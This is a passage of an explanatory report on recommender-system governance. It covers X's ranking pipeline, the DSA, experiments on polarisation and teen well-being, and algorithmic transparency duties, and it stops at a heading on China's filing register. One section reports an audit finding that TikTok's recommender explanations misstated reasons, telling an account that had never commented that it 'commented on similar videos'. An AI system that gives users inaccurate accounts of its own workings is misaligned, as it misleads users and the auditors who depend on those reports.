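# Governing recommendation algorithms, and how the work compares with other AI safety priorities

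## How feeds are ranked and where rules can change them

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a user from a much larger pool. Recommenders fill the main feeds of Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and X, and they also choose songs, news stories and products in online shops. Unlike with a search engine, the user doesn't have to ask for anything. On the European Commission's list of the largest online services, updated on 6 November 2026, YouTube has 416.6 million monthly users in the European Union alone and TikTok has 135.9 million, by the companies' own count.

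Critics blame these systems for harm to teenagers' mental health, political hostility and the spread of falsehoods. But *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the evidence on adolescent well-being and polarisation as mixed, with effects in both directions. Lawmakers have acted anyway, above all in the EU, whose Digital Services Act (DSA) of 2022 regulates online platforms and puts the strictest duties on the largest.

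People who work on AI safety have also taken an interest. In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, Vendrov and Nixon argued that making recommenders serve their users' values is among the best causes open to effective altruists, people who try to direct money and careers to wherever they do the most good. They argued this partly because the work would carry over to the safety of far more capable AI. They also raised the most serious objection, that companies may fix recommenders anyway, in which case extra effort would achieve little. Judging either the rules or that argument requires knowing what happens between a user opening an app and the first post appearing.

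### From a pool of posts to a feed

Before ranking, the platform's moderators and software remove items that break its rules. Billions of items can remain, too many to examine closely, so the recommender first makes a fast, coarse selection of a few hundred to a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment.

X, formerly Twitter, has published the code of its "For You" feed with a description of how it works. According to X (2026), the feed draws candidate posts from recent posts by accounts the user follows and from posts by everyone else that a machine-learning model retrieves. For the second group, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers and another does the same for every post. The system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's, measured by the dot product of the two lists. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user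 has already seen and anything from blocked accounts.

Next, a model estimates how likely the user is to take each of a set of actions on each candidate. X's model, a transformer (the type of neural network behind chatbots), outputs fifteen such probabilities. Most are for actions a platform would welcome, such as liking, replying, reposting or pausing to read. Four are for signs of dislike: tapping "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. X's engineers write that they have removed every hand-engineered feature and most rules of thumb from the system, leaving the model to learn from what the user previously liked, replied to and shared.

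A third step turns the probabilities into one number:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability of the action)

The sum covers all the actions, and each weight sets how much an action counts. X gives blocks, mutes and reports negative weights, so posts likely to provoke them rank lower. Many systems add other signals to the sum, such as the credibility of the source.

The last step adjusts the feed as a whole. X's model scores each post independently of the others in the batch, which keeps the scores consistent, but ten posts by one author could all rank at the top. X therefore lowers the scores of additional posts by the same author before it picks the top posts. Other platforms re-rank for variety of topic or source. At X, a final filter then removes deleted posts, spam and gore.

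### Two posts, two sets of weights

Suppose two videos, A and B, compete for the top slot in one user's feed. The platform's model predicts three of the user's behaviours and how the user would answer a survey asking whether the video was worth their time. Facebook has asked users such a question, and YouTube runs satisfaction surveys. Only a tiny share of users answer these surveys, but a model can learn from their answers to predict everyone else's.

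| Predicted response | Post A | Post B | First weights | Second weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.10 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Comment | 0.02 | 0.01 | 5 | 5 |
| Watched to the end | 0.60 | 0.35 | 1 | 0 |
| "Worth my time" | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0 | 1 |

With the first set of weights, A scores 0.10 + (5 × 0.02) + 0.60 = 0.80 and B scores 0.12 + (5 × 0.01) + 0.35 = 0.52, so A ranks first. With the second set, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.40 and B scores 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.77, so B ranks first. The order changes because two weights changed, while the user, the videos and the predictions stayed the same.

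A rule that forbids a signal may produce a different feed from a rule that requires one. If the platform sets the weight on watching to zero and puts nothing in its place, A still ranks above B, by 0.20 to 0.17. If it keeps that weight at 1 and gives the survey answer any weight above 0.7, B ranks above A.

The effect of a weight also depends on how likely the event is. Comments carry the largest weight in the table, yet under the first weights watching to the end supplies three quarters of A's score because it is much more likely to happen. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, an unofficial reading of code that X released in August 2026, gives a like a weight of 0.5 and a report a weight of −234, and concludes that one angry person's report does more damage than 400 likes do good. But the formula in X's description multiplies weights by predicted probabilities, not by a count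 of actual reports. If Malk's weights are right, a post with a one-in-a-thousand predicted chance of a report would lose 0.234 points, about what it would gain from a 47% predicted chance of a like.

Re-ranking can also change which video ranks higher. On Malk's reading, X reduces the score of an author's second post to 62% of its original value. If another video by A's author already sat higher in the feed, the same rule would lower A's score from 0.80 to just under 0.50, and B would rank above A without any change to the weights.

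### Why platforms rank by engagement

The first set of weights is a simple example of optimising for engagement, which means measured behaviour such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. Platforms choose these behaviours because they believe them to be correlated with value to the user, the platform or someone else. To some extent they surely are, since people tend to watch what they enjoy. *Compass* (2026), a paper on feeds that learn from users' own reflections, traces the practice to revealed preference, the idea in economics that people's choices show what they want.

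Platforms also rank by engagement for practical and commercial reasons. Every session produces behavioural data, whereas a platform can show people only so many surveys. *Compass* cites evidence that engagement-ranked feeds keep users on the platform longer than chronological ones, and users who stay longer see more advertisements. When Twitter first released part of its ranking code in 2023, Messing noted in *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* that it was unusual for a company to expose something so central to how it makes money. But the link between engagement and revenue is looser than critics sometimes assume. Stray and colleagues point out that a separate recommender often selects the advertisements, and that subscription services care mostly about keeping their customers.

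What people do can still differ from what they would endorse. Someone may watch a string of quarrels to the end and, if asked that evening, wish the app had shown them something else. Their viewing time then conflicts with their explicit preference, which is what a user says they want through a setting, a survey answer or a "not interested" button. Vendrov and Nixon go beyond explicit preferences and aim for what users would want if they had more information and more time to think. No platform can measure that directly, so a survey answer is also a proxy, though probably a closer one than viewing time.

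The gap between the usual metrics and what users care about depends on the content. Vendrov and Nixon called the correlation weak but gave no figure. The evidence is better for political posts. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) found that Twitter users did not prefer the political tweets that engagement ranking chose for them. However, ranking by stated preference risked showing people more of what they already agreed with.

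Part of the problem is measurement. If older people read more slowly, a system that ranks by reading time will overestimate how satisfied they are. What a metric measures also changes once people know that decisions depend on it, which economists call Goodhart's law. Malk's thread is a small example. After listing the weights, Malk advises readers to write posts whose links people will want to copy, because copying a link carries forty times the weight of a like. If enough people follow the advice, copied links will be a worse measure of which posts are good.

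In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed news feeds for imagined people. They tended to think that platforms keep using engagement metrics because these suit the platforms, whatever users value. The participants were guessing at companies' motives from outside, but their guess is plausible. Vendrov and Nixon offered a kinder explanation, that the research is hard and no single firm captures enough of the benefit to pay for it. They expected companies to invest heavily once someone had shown that better-aligned recommenders were practical and profitable. X has recently worked on measuring behaviour in finer detail. In October 2026 its owner, Elon Musk, said the company was developing models that better predict viewing time and completed reading, according to International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes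 X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026).

### Where each policy lever acts

Governments have five main ways to influence how feeds are ranked. Design rules and liability can change the ranking. Disclosure, audits and data access let outsiders examine it, but these have an effect only if someone acts on the findings.

A design rule can change any stage of the pipeline. It can keep certain items out of the candidate pool for children, or require variety at the re-ranking stage. It can also govern the weighted sum. Martin (2026), in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, reports that the European Commission wants TikTok to rank by what users explicitly say they want and not by how long they watch. The Commission has also proposed a KIDS Act that would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Because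 of the word "solely", a platform could arguably comply by adding a survey weight of 0.1 to the first weights in the example above, and A would still come first. Another kind of design rule lets users bypass prediction and scoring, for instance with a chronological feed. Rijo (2026), in *TikTok faces one-hour default teen feed limit in California after court loss*, describes California's SB 976, which makes personalised feeds for minors depend on a parent's consent.

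Liability acts on the company's goals rather than directly on the ranking. If lawsuits make harm expensive, the company has a reason to change its ranking weights, and nobody in government has to know which ones. But the company also chooses the remedy, and the cheapest way to reduce its legal exposure may leave the ranking unchanged. Commission officials said TikTok's recent settlement in Alabama "does not go as deep" into the recommendation system as their own case.

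Disclosure works best for the parts of a ranking system that people can write down, mostly the list of signals and their weights, and less well for the prediction model. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* explains that earlier versions of X's code contained visible preferences, including one for Musk's own posts, but any slant in the newer version would be inside a trained model, where someone reading the source code will not find it. Since August 2026, X has also let users who post regularly download a file on how the ranking system treated their posts and account, Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub*.

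The word "audit" covers two different activities. In a behavioural audit, testers feed the recommender controlled inputs, often through simulated accounts, and record what it recommends. This method captures the combined effect of every stage but usually cannot show which stage produced it. In a compliance audit, a paid outside firm checks whether the platform meets its legal duties, largely from documents, interviews and internal controls. The firm examines who may change a weight in the pipeline and what tests they must run first. Stray and colleagues describe companies setting numerical guardrails, such as a limit on how much any later product change may reduce diversity. A compliance auditor can check that a guardrail exists and that staff kept to it.

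Data access gives researchers the pipeline's records, such as what each user saw and did next, their survey answers, and the results of the company's own experiments. They need these records to connect a feed to its effects on people, because simulated accounts and code repositories can't be used to measure changes in mood or sleep.

### The Digital Services Act

Most of the evidence on how these levers perform comes from the DSA. It places basic obligations on every intermediary service and adds further ones in turn for hosting services, online platforms, and very large online platforms and search engines, according to a European Commission report on its enforcement. A service counts as very large if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, roughly 10% of the population, and the Commission has designated it (EU Law Analysis, 2026). Any online platform that is not a small business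 must state the main parameters of its recommender in its terms and conditions. A very large platform must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are society-wide risks such as harm to minors, public health, elections or fundamental rights. It must pay for a yearly independent audit, give data to vetted researchers approved by a national regulator, and let users choose a feed without personalisation. The European Commission's *The Digital Services Act* lists that choice among the rights of every citizen. The Commission enforces the duties specific to very large services and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue. In early November 2026 it had 25 platforms and three search engines on its list. They include shops, a maps service and Wikipedia, so the same general duties have to suit a clothing retailer as well as TikTok. The Commission added the newest entries, ChatGPT,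 Reddit and Roblox, on 31 August, and they have until the end of December to comply (PPC Land, 2026).

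## Finding out whether the ranking causes the harm

Changing the ranking reduces a systemic risk only if the ranking is one of its causes. Suppose a regulator finds that people whose feeds are full of political quarrels dislike their opponents more than other people do. The ranking may have made them hostile, or they may have been hostile already, followed accounts to match, and so trained the recommender to show them quarrels. The posts might also do the damage in whatever order they appear. And some harms may come from the time spent scrolling, since someone who scrolls until two in the morning loses sleep whatever the feed shows.

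### Separating the ranking from everything else

To isolate the effect of the ranking, researchers need two groups of people who differ only in how a recommender orders their posts. They can create these groups by randomly choosing which of a platform's existing users get a different ranking. With enough people, the groups will be similar on average in temperament, politics and habits, and statistical tests account for the remaining chance differences. The new ranking may also change how much time people spend on the platform, because a duller feed is easier to close. This is part of the ranking's effect, and policymakers usually want to count it, but a harm may then fall because people scroll less rather than because they see better posts.

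In other experiments, researchers pay people to leave a platform for some weeks or ask them to use it less. Leaving Facebook removes the ranking along with the content, the contact with friends there and the time spent on the site, so these experiments can't show what a different ranking would do.

Whether ranking appears to cause harm also depends on which feed it is compared with. A chronological feed also ranks posts, and it favours accounts that post often. X's algorithmic feed includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so switching it off changes which posts can appear as well as their order.

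Comparing people by the feed they chose doesn't show whether the ranking causes harm. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) surveyed American users of X for *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were older than those on the default algorithmic one, and more often white (82% against 77%) and college-educated (63% against 56%). They also relied on X more for hard news. Any of these differences could produce a gap in political views even if the algorithm had no effect.

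Correlations between screen time and teenage distress have the same weakness. *Addictive design on online platforms* (Negreiro and Anaç, 2026), a European Parliament research note on the TikTok case, cites a link between more than three hours a day online and higher levels of depression and anxiety. The link would also appear if unhappy teenagers turned to their phones. *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study that followed more than 11,000 American adolescents for five years. Addiction-like use and depressive symptoms seemed to reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, particularly among girls, but the study found no such cycle for anxiety. Following the same people over time is better than a single survey, but trouble at home could still cause both the scrolling and the low mood. Measuring "addiction-like use" also doesn't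 separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of notifications, autoplay and friends who expect a reply.

### The 2020 election studies with Meta

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta ran several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In one, described in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023), researchers gave a random group of consenting users a reverse-chronological feed from late September to late December. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, one hypothesis was that this would reduce polarisation over political issues. The users' polarisation and political attitudes did not detectably change, though they spent much less time on the platforms and saw more content from untrustworthy sources.

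Two other experiments changed the ranking in different ways. One removed all reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users for three months. The users clicked less and saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, but Princeton's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports no change in their polarisation or political attitudes. The other cut content from like-minded sources by about a third, as one of the researchers explains in the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*. Users saw more from people and pages with other political leanings, but their polarisation did not change either.

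Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) later challenged the chronological experiment in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a letter to *Science*. They pointed out that Meta had made 63 emergency "break-glass" changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. The algorithmic feed was the experiment's control condition, so the feed that Guess and colleagues compared with the chronological one changed partway through. Their paper did not mention the emergency changes, although it did acknowledge that a different ranking system might have given different results.

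The size of the problem is uncertain. Guess and colleagues reported that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% in a period that began on election day and overlapped with the experiment. If the two figures were comparable and the emergency changes caused the whole fall, Facebook's ordinary algorithm would still have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed (0.591 ÷ 0.76 ≈ 0.78). But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and the periods only partly overlap. A surge of false election stories may also have hidden part of the emergency changes' effect, which would make the ordinary algorithm's advantage even smaller.

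The dispute matters less for the null result on attitudes, but it still matters. The emergency changes made the control group's feed cleaner than usual, so a chronological feed might have compared better with Facebook's normal ranking. The episode also showed how fragile such experiments are. The academics had registered their plans in advance, but platforms don't register changes to their algorithms, and the timing and effects of most of the 63 changes still aren't public.

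### Experiments without the platform's help

Since then, researchers have found ways to change feeds without asking the company. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension that reorders a user's X feed before it appears on the screen. Affective polarisation is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party, rather than disagreement about policy.

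The preprint *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024) describes the method. A language model scored each political post for eight features, including partisan animosity, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of the average feed. The ten-day study took place in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 American partisans completed it. The first three days served as a baseline. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds. A parallel experiment, with 529 people, added more hostile posts to its treatment group's feeds.

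People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 to 100. People who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The team estimates that each effect is about as large as the change over three years of rising partisan hostility in the United States, but the 95% confidence intervals come close to zero (0.15 to 4.06 for the first). In surveys that appeared inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness, by about 5 and 4 points out of 100. These emotional effects did not appear in the survey after the experiment. Time on X and rates of liking and reposting did not change significantly.

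The symmetry is persuasive, and about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they probably weren't just giving the answers the researchers wanted. But the treatment lasted a week, and the team recruited only people whose feeds were at least 5% political. The team also tested the effect of hostile posts, but didn't test whether X's algorithm shows more of them than another ranking would. The researchers think it probably does, because political posts attract more engagement than other posts, but in their data hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones.

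Gauthier and colleagues tested X's algorithm itself. In the summer of 2023 they paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished. About three quarters had been on the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest on the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and off separately.

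Switching the algorithm on moved people's views on policy and current events to the right. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 25.2% of those assigned to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Negative views of Ukraine's president were also more common, at 40.9% compared with 33.4%. On an index of all the questions about policy and current events, the shift was 0.12 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around the average, and researchers usually call a shift below 0.2 small.) Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed affective polarisation, party identification or well-being.

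Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed posts by news organisations 58% less often and posts by political activists 27% more often. People who switched it on began to follow conservative activists. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts. Switching the algorithm off doesn't undo the follows, so users keep seeing much of what it had promoted. If this explanation is right, the Meta experiment may have found no effect because the algorithm had already changed whom participants followed before the experiment began.

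The "on" results rest on about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed, so another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that such people react differently. The asymmetry remained after adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits, but the adjustment couldn't account for differences in personality. Most participants also reported their own compliance, and the political direction of the effect was observed on one platform in one summer. Randomly assigning new users a feed on the day they join would help decide between the two explanations.

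The longest and largest of the independent experiments is the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, a competition in which researchers proposed alternative rankings and expert judges chose among them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested three winning entries and two rankers of their own with 9,386 American adults, on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. Some rankers promoted "bridging" posts, which have qualities such as compassion and reasoning or appeal to both parties, and one of these rankers also demoted insults and outrage. Another ranker inserted posts from credible news outlets, and another replaced political posts with ones that challenge stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.

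On average, the five new rankings reduced affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other by 1.5 degrees. Only two rankings had significant effects individually, the one that both demoted outrage and promoted bridging posts (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044). The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy for the other side or support for partisan violence. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit but rose by 0.32 on X, so rankings like these don't always reduce the time people spend on a platform. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly in the news and stereotype groups.

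A small real effect on polarisation seems more likely than none, though there are reasons for doubt. The team had ten main outcomes, and anyone who tests ten unrelated outcomes of a useless treatment has a 40% chance of at least one "significant" result at the 5% level. Attrition was also heavy. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for a week and 3,739 answered the last survey, although dropout didn't differ between the groups. In the result's favour, the researchers had committed in advance to pooling the five rankers, all five estimates are in the same direction, and the size is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found with a different design. The extension worked only on desktop computers, which would make the measured effect smaller than that of a change to the phone app.

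Changing which kinds of posts rank highly therefore has better support as a way to reduce hostility between parties than replacing the algorithm with a chronological feed. Neither approach has had a large effect on individuals.

### Minors' mental health

The public argument is mostly about teenagers, but most of the relevant experiments tested something other than ranking or studied a different age group. Deactivation experiments come closest to measuring the effect of social media as a whole. *Redes sociales, algoritmos, IA y bienestar de los adolescentes*, a Spanish review by Sanz, Sainz González and colleagues (2026), puts the gain in emotional well-being from leaving Facebook or Instagram for several weeks at 0.04 to 0.09 standard deviations. The participants were adults, and the reviewers found hardly any experiments on adolescents.

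Asking people to cut down has done no better. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports on four experiments in which researchers told more than 870 young adults to limit social media to 30 or 60 minutes a day. Their mental health did not improve. The vast majority exceeded their limits, so the experiments are better evidence about the effect of giving such instructions than about the effect of using social media less. *Social Media Detox and Youth Mental Health* did find a benefit when it offered people aged 18 to 24 an optional week off. But psychologists pointed out in The Star's *Study finds mental health benefit to one-week social media break* (2025) that the participants were not randomly assigned, and that people who volunteer for a break may be those who expect it to help.

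Australia's ban on social media accounts for under-16s, in force since 10 December 2025, is a much larger test, but so far a poor one. eSafety, the online safety regulator, collected the data for its *Early days, early insights* (2026) three months after the ban began. Account ownership among under-16s had fallen only from 52% to 42%, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Study: Most Australian Teens Still on Social Media*, and more than 65% of children said the ban had made no difference to their lives, according to Politis' *Most Australian Teenagers Still Using Social Media Despite Under-16 Ban*. Compliance may have worsened since then. Sanz and colleagues cite an estimate that 27% of 14- and 15-year-olds complied after four months and about 6% after six. The regulator will follow over 4,000 children and their families for two years, but even with perfect compliance, the evaluation would measure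 the effect of having an account and could not isolate the effect of how the feed is ranked.

Two better experiments are planned or under way, but both restrict social media use and leave the ranking unchanged. Researchers in Bradford, England, will randomise whole schools in ISRCTN's *The IRL Trial* (2026) to test restricted use among pupils in years 8 to 10. The trial had not begun recruiting when they registered it in July. Georgetown University is enrolling children aged 11 to 14 for what it calls the first field experiment in that age group, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Does Social Media Impact Adolescent Mental Health?*. The British government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) with 13- to 17-year-olds, which included a night-time curfew, relied on interviews and were not designed to establish causes.

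Researchers have mostly studied the feed itself by asking users what they think it does to them. *Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (2026) reviews this work, in which some people say that algorithmic curation led them to social support and to others with the same illness, and some say that it triggered or worsened their symptoms. These accounts are a good source of hypotheses, but users can't observe how they would have felt with another ranking. The experiments that varied the ranking found no effect on general well-being, and all their participants were adults. Anyone who wants to regulate ranking to protect teenagers' mental health is therefore extrapolating, either from adults or from the effects of social media as a whole.

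An average effect near zero can also hide serious harm to a few users. If a feed made 2% of its users worse off by one standard deviation and didn't affect the rest, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, which none of these trials could reliably detect. Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* similarly distinguishes measurable effects on the whole population from whether the product is safe. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, the best-known advocates of the view that social media is harming a generation, argue in the World Happiness Report (2026) that direct harms such as sextortion and cyberbullying are widespread enough to count as population-level harm. Even if they are right, the ranking may be a minor cause. Sextortion usually happens in private messages, where limiting contact from strangers would probably help more than changing the ranking weights.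 Ranking changes are better suited to a feed that keeps serving diet videos to a girl with an eating disorder.

### From individuals to whole societies

All the feed experiments described so far changed the feeds of scattered individuals while nearly everyone around them kept the old one. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, explains what such trials leave out. Let Y be a person's outcome, such as a depression score, which may depend on their own feed and on everyone else's. A trial of this kind estimates roughly the average of

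local effect = Y(own feed new, others' old) − Y(own feed old, others' old)

whereas a platform-wide rule would produce the average of

global effect = Y(own feed new, others' new) − Y(own feed old, others' old)

Felton defines these for quitting social media, but they apply equally to a change in ranking. Subtracting the first from the second gives Y(own new, others' new) − Y(own new, others' old). This is the effect of everyone else's switch on a person who has already switched, and a trial with a few scattered participants doesn't measure it.

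In Felton's examples, a teenage girl who quits social media still sees the posts her friends show her, may catch their low mood, and misses out if they socialise mainly online. Experiments on ranking probably miss a larger effect, the one on people who write the posts. Suppose a newspaper reaches a million readers on a platform and researchers re-rank the feeds of 10,000 of them. This affects at most 1% of the audience for an enraging headline, and no editor will change their headlines for that. If the platform re-ranked everyone's feed, the headline might stop making money. Incentives would change in the same way for politicians who write for the feed. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarisation more than their experiment did, partly because of these incentives and partly because less polarised users share less polarising posts. Their design could not test either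 effect.

The length of a trial and the participants' past use of social media also matter. Most trials of quitting last one to three weeks and involve people who have used social media for years, whereas the popular worry is about children who join and stay. If joining creates a lasting habit of comparing oneself with others, three weeks away may do little to undo it. For ranking, the equivalent lasting effect would be the accounts that people on X continue to follow.

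These arguments show that a null result in individuals is compatible with a large effect on society, but they give no reason to think the large effect exists. The society-wide effect that individual trials miss could be zero or have the opposite sign. Felton notes that widespread use might push companies to remove harmful content. And if a platform rewarded bridging posts, publishers might learn to score well on the classifier without becoming more constructive, so it can be unclear whether an intervention helps or harms. A campaigner who answers every disappointing trial by pointing to society-wide effects is making a claim that no such trial could refute, and ought to say what evidence would refute it.

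Researchers can randomise whole schools, and platforms could randomise whole towns or regions, so that friends and local publishers experience the change together. Platform-wide changes also provide evidence when the company discloses their dates. In one rare example, views of untrustworthy news fell after Meta's emergency measures, although the election happened at the same time.

Simulations are cheaper than experiments on real users but less convincing. Pisani, Gravino and Prevedello (2026), in *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement*, fitted a model to retweets of Italian politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. One part of the model determines which posts users see and another determines which they retweet, so the researchers could replace the first with a chronological feed without changing the second. They used modularity,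 a standard network statistic, to measure how far the audiences of politicians and outlets divide into separate camps. Modularity fell by 0.11 on average. It fell in every simulation when all users switched to the chronological feed, and in 86% of simulations when only a tenth did. Warnings about manipulation techniques and reminders to consider accuracy, which target users' behaviour, left it essentially unchanged.

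No experiment on individuals could have measured that outcome. But the model treats what politicians and outlets post as fixed, so it excludes the reaction that would matter most, a change in what they post. It also assumes that people never retweet an account they didn't retweet the month before. Pisani and colleagues checked the model against months when Twitter ran its usual feeds, and found a correlation of 0.61 between simulated and actual segregation. Nobody has checked its predictions for a wholly chronological Twitter. Even if audiences became less segregated, they might not like each other any better.

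### The evidence for each harm

The ratings below are for the effect of ranking, not of social media as a whole. "Moderate" means at least two randomised experiments support an effect, and "limited" means one does.

| Harm | Causal evidence | Ranking change tested |
|---|---|---|
| Hostility towards the other party | Moderate, for a small effect | Demoting hostile posts (Piccardi and colleagues) and five prosocial rankers (Stray and colleagues) moved feelings by about 1.5 to 2.5 degrees out of 100. Chronological feeds had no detectable effect. |
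| Shifts in political opinion | Limited, from one platform in 2023 | Switching X's algorithm on moved views to the right by 0.12 standard deviations. Switching it off did not move them back (Gauthier and colleagues). |
| Seeing untrustworthy news | Moderate, but the size is in dispute | A chronological feed increased it (Guess and colleagues). Removing reshares reduced it (Princeton SPIA). |
| Anger and sadness while scrolling | Limited, and short-lived | Demoting hostile posts reduced both by about 4 to 5 points out of 100 (Piccardi and colleagues). |
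| Lower well-being in adults | No effect found in two experiments | X's algorithm on or off (Gauthier and colleagues), and five prosocial rankers (Stray and colleagues). |
| Depression and anxiety in minors | None for ranking | None. Studies of minors have varied or measured their use of social media, not the order of their posts. |
| Audiences split into separate camps | Simulation only | A chronological feed reduced segregation in a model of Italian Twitter (Pisani and colleagues). |
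| More divisive output from publishers and politicians | None from these experiments | None at the scale needed to change their incentives. |

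## Requiring platforms to explain their algorithms

The dispute over Meta's 63 emergency changes would be easier to settle if the law had required the company to publish the date and content of each one. A duty to explain a ranking system is also easier to justify than most rules on feeds, because a government can demand an explanation before anyone has shown that the ranking does harm. But under the duties now in force, platforms mostly publish descriptions so general that a reader could have guessed them.

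### Choices in drafting a duty

Legislators have to decide who should receive the explanation, what it should cover and how to verify it. A user may want to know why a video appeared and how to see fewer like it. A regulator investigating a surge in diet videos needs weights, internal labels and experiment results. Most of this would be meaningless to the user but useful to a competitor. Publishing everything would inform journalists and researchers, but it would also help spammers. *Regulating high-reach AI* (2024) argues that transparency to oversight bodies matters most for risks that add up across many users.

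The explanation can cover the main signals, their weights, the source code, the training data and later changes to any of these. A list of signals alone doesn't show how much each one counts. If the platform in the earlier example used all four signals, it could reverse the order of the two videos by raising the survey's weight from 0.1 to 1, without changing its published list. Weights alone aren't enough either, because they multiply predictions that depend on the model's training data.

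Outsiders can check an explanation against how the platform behaves, and inspectors can check it against the company's internal systems. Both checks require an explanation specific enough to be proved false, unlike "We show you what is relevant to you."

### Article 27 of the DSA

The European Commission can enforce Article 27 against the largest platforms. Paragraph 1 requires a platform to state its main parameters "in plain and intelligible language", along with any options users have to change them. Under paragraph 2, the platform must explain why it suggests certain information to the user, giving at least the "most significant" criteria and "the reasons for the relative importance of those parameters". The law firm Freshfields notes in *Algorithmic transparency under the DSA* that the duty doesn't apply to search engines or cover every parameter.

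So a company has to explain the relative importance of its signals, but it doesn't have to give numbers. It is also unclear what makes a criterion "most significant". Under the first set of weights in the example, comments had the largest weight but viewing contributed most to A's score, so a company could defend naming either.

Companies have largely settled such questions for themselves. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, a research centre on technology policy, found that some platforms define terms such as "main parameters" in their own ways, while others don't define them. Tech Policy Press' *From Ambiguity to Accountability* compares three readings of "plain and intelligible". Pinterest takes it to mean avoiding acronyms and technical terms, Snap using straightforward vocabulary, and TikTok writing for a general audience with varying technical skill. A company could meet any of these standards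 without telling readers much about how it ranks content.

Freshfields gives watch history, time spent, location and user ratings as examples of parameters. Pixel Envy's *TikTok to Begin Showing Users Why a Video Was Recommended to Them* quotes TikTok as saying that it ranks videos by "a combination of factors based on your activity on our app", a description that would be true of almost any weights.

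The EU had already set a more demanding standard for businesses that sell through platforms. Under a 2019 regulation, platforms' descriptions of their rankings should cover all the main parameters and do more than list them, according to *An Empirical Study on Compliance with Ranking Transparency in the Software Documentation* (2023). One aim was to let businesses compare platforms' ranking practices. Sellers whose income depends on the ranking have a better reason to read the explanation than ordinary users do.

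### TikTok's reasons for individual videos

Article 27 of the DSA concerns how the recommender works in general. *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) points out that the DSA requires explanations of individual items only for advertisements, under Article 26. TikTok nevertheless built a tool that gives users reasons why particular videos appear in their feeds.

Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024), in *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, tested these reasons with automated accounts. They controlled everything the accounts did, so they could compare TikTok's stated reasons with each account's real history. One account had never posted a comment, yet TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as a reason for 34% of the videos it recommended to that account. Some generic reasons, such as a video's popularity in the user's country, always appeared.

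The 34% figure covers one account and one stated reason, so it isn't an error rate for the whole tool, but it is far too high for an occasional glitch. The researchers caught the error because the explanation was specific. A vaguer explanation, such as that a video is popular in the user's country, is harder to disprove and less useful to the user. By the time Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) wrote *Beyond the Checkbox*, an analysis of the first DSA audit reports, the explanation feature had disappeared. They warn that auditors who rely on a platform's own explanations may be checking compliance against inaccurate information.

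When a neural network ranks videos using a person's whole history, there may be no short, accurate explanation of why it recommended a particular one. A company could instead report what would have changed the result, for example that the video would not have appeared if the user hadn't watched two others by the same creator. Researchers could test such a statement using accounts they control.

### China's filing register

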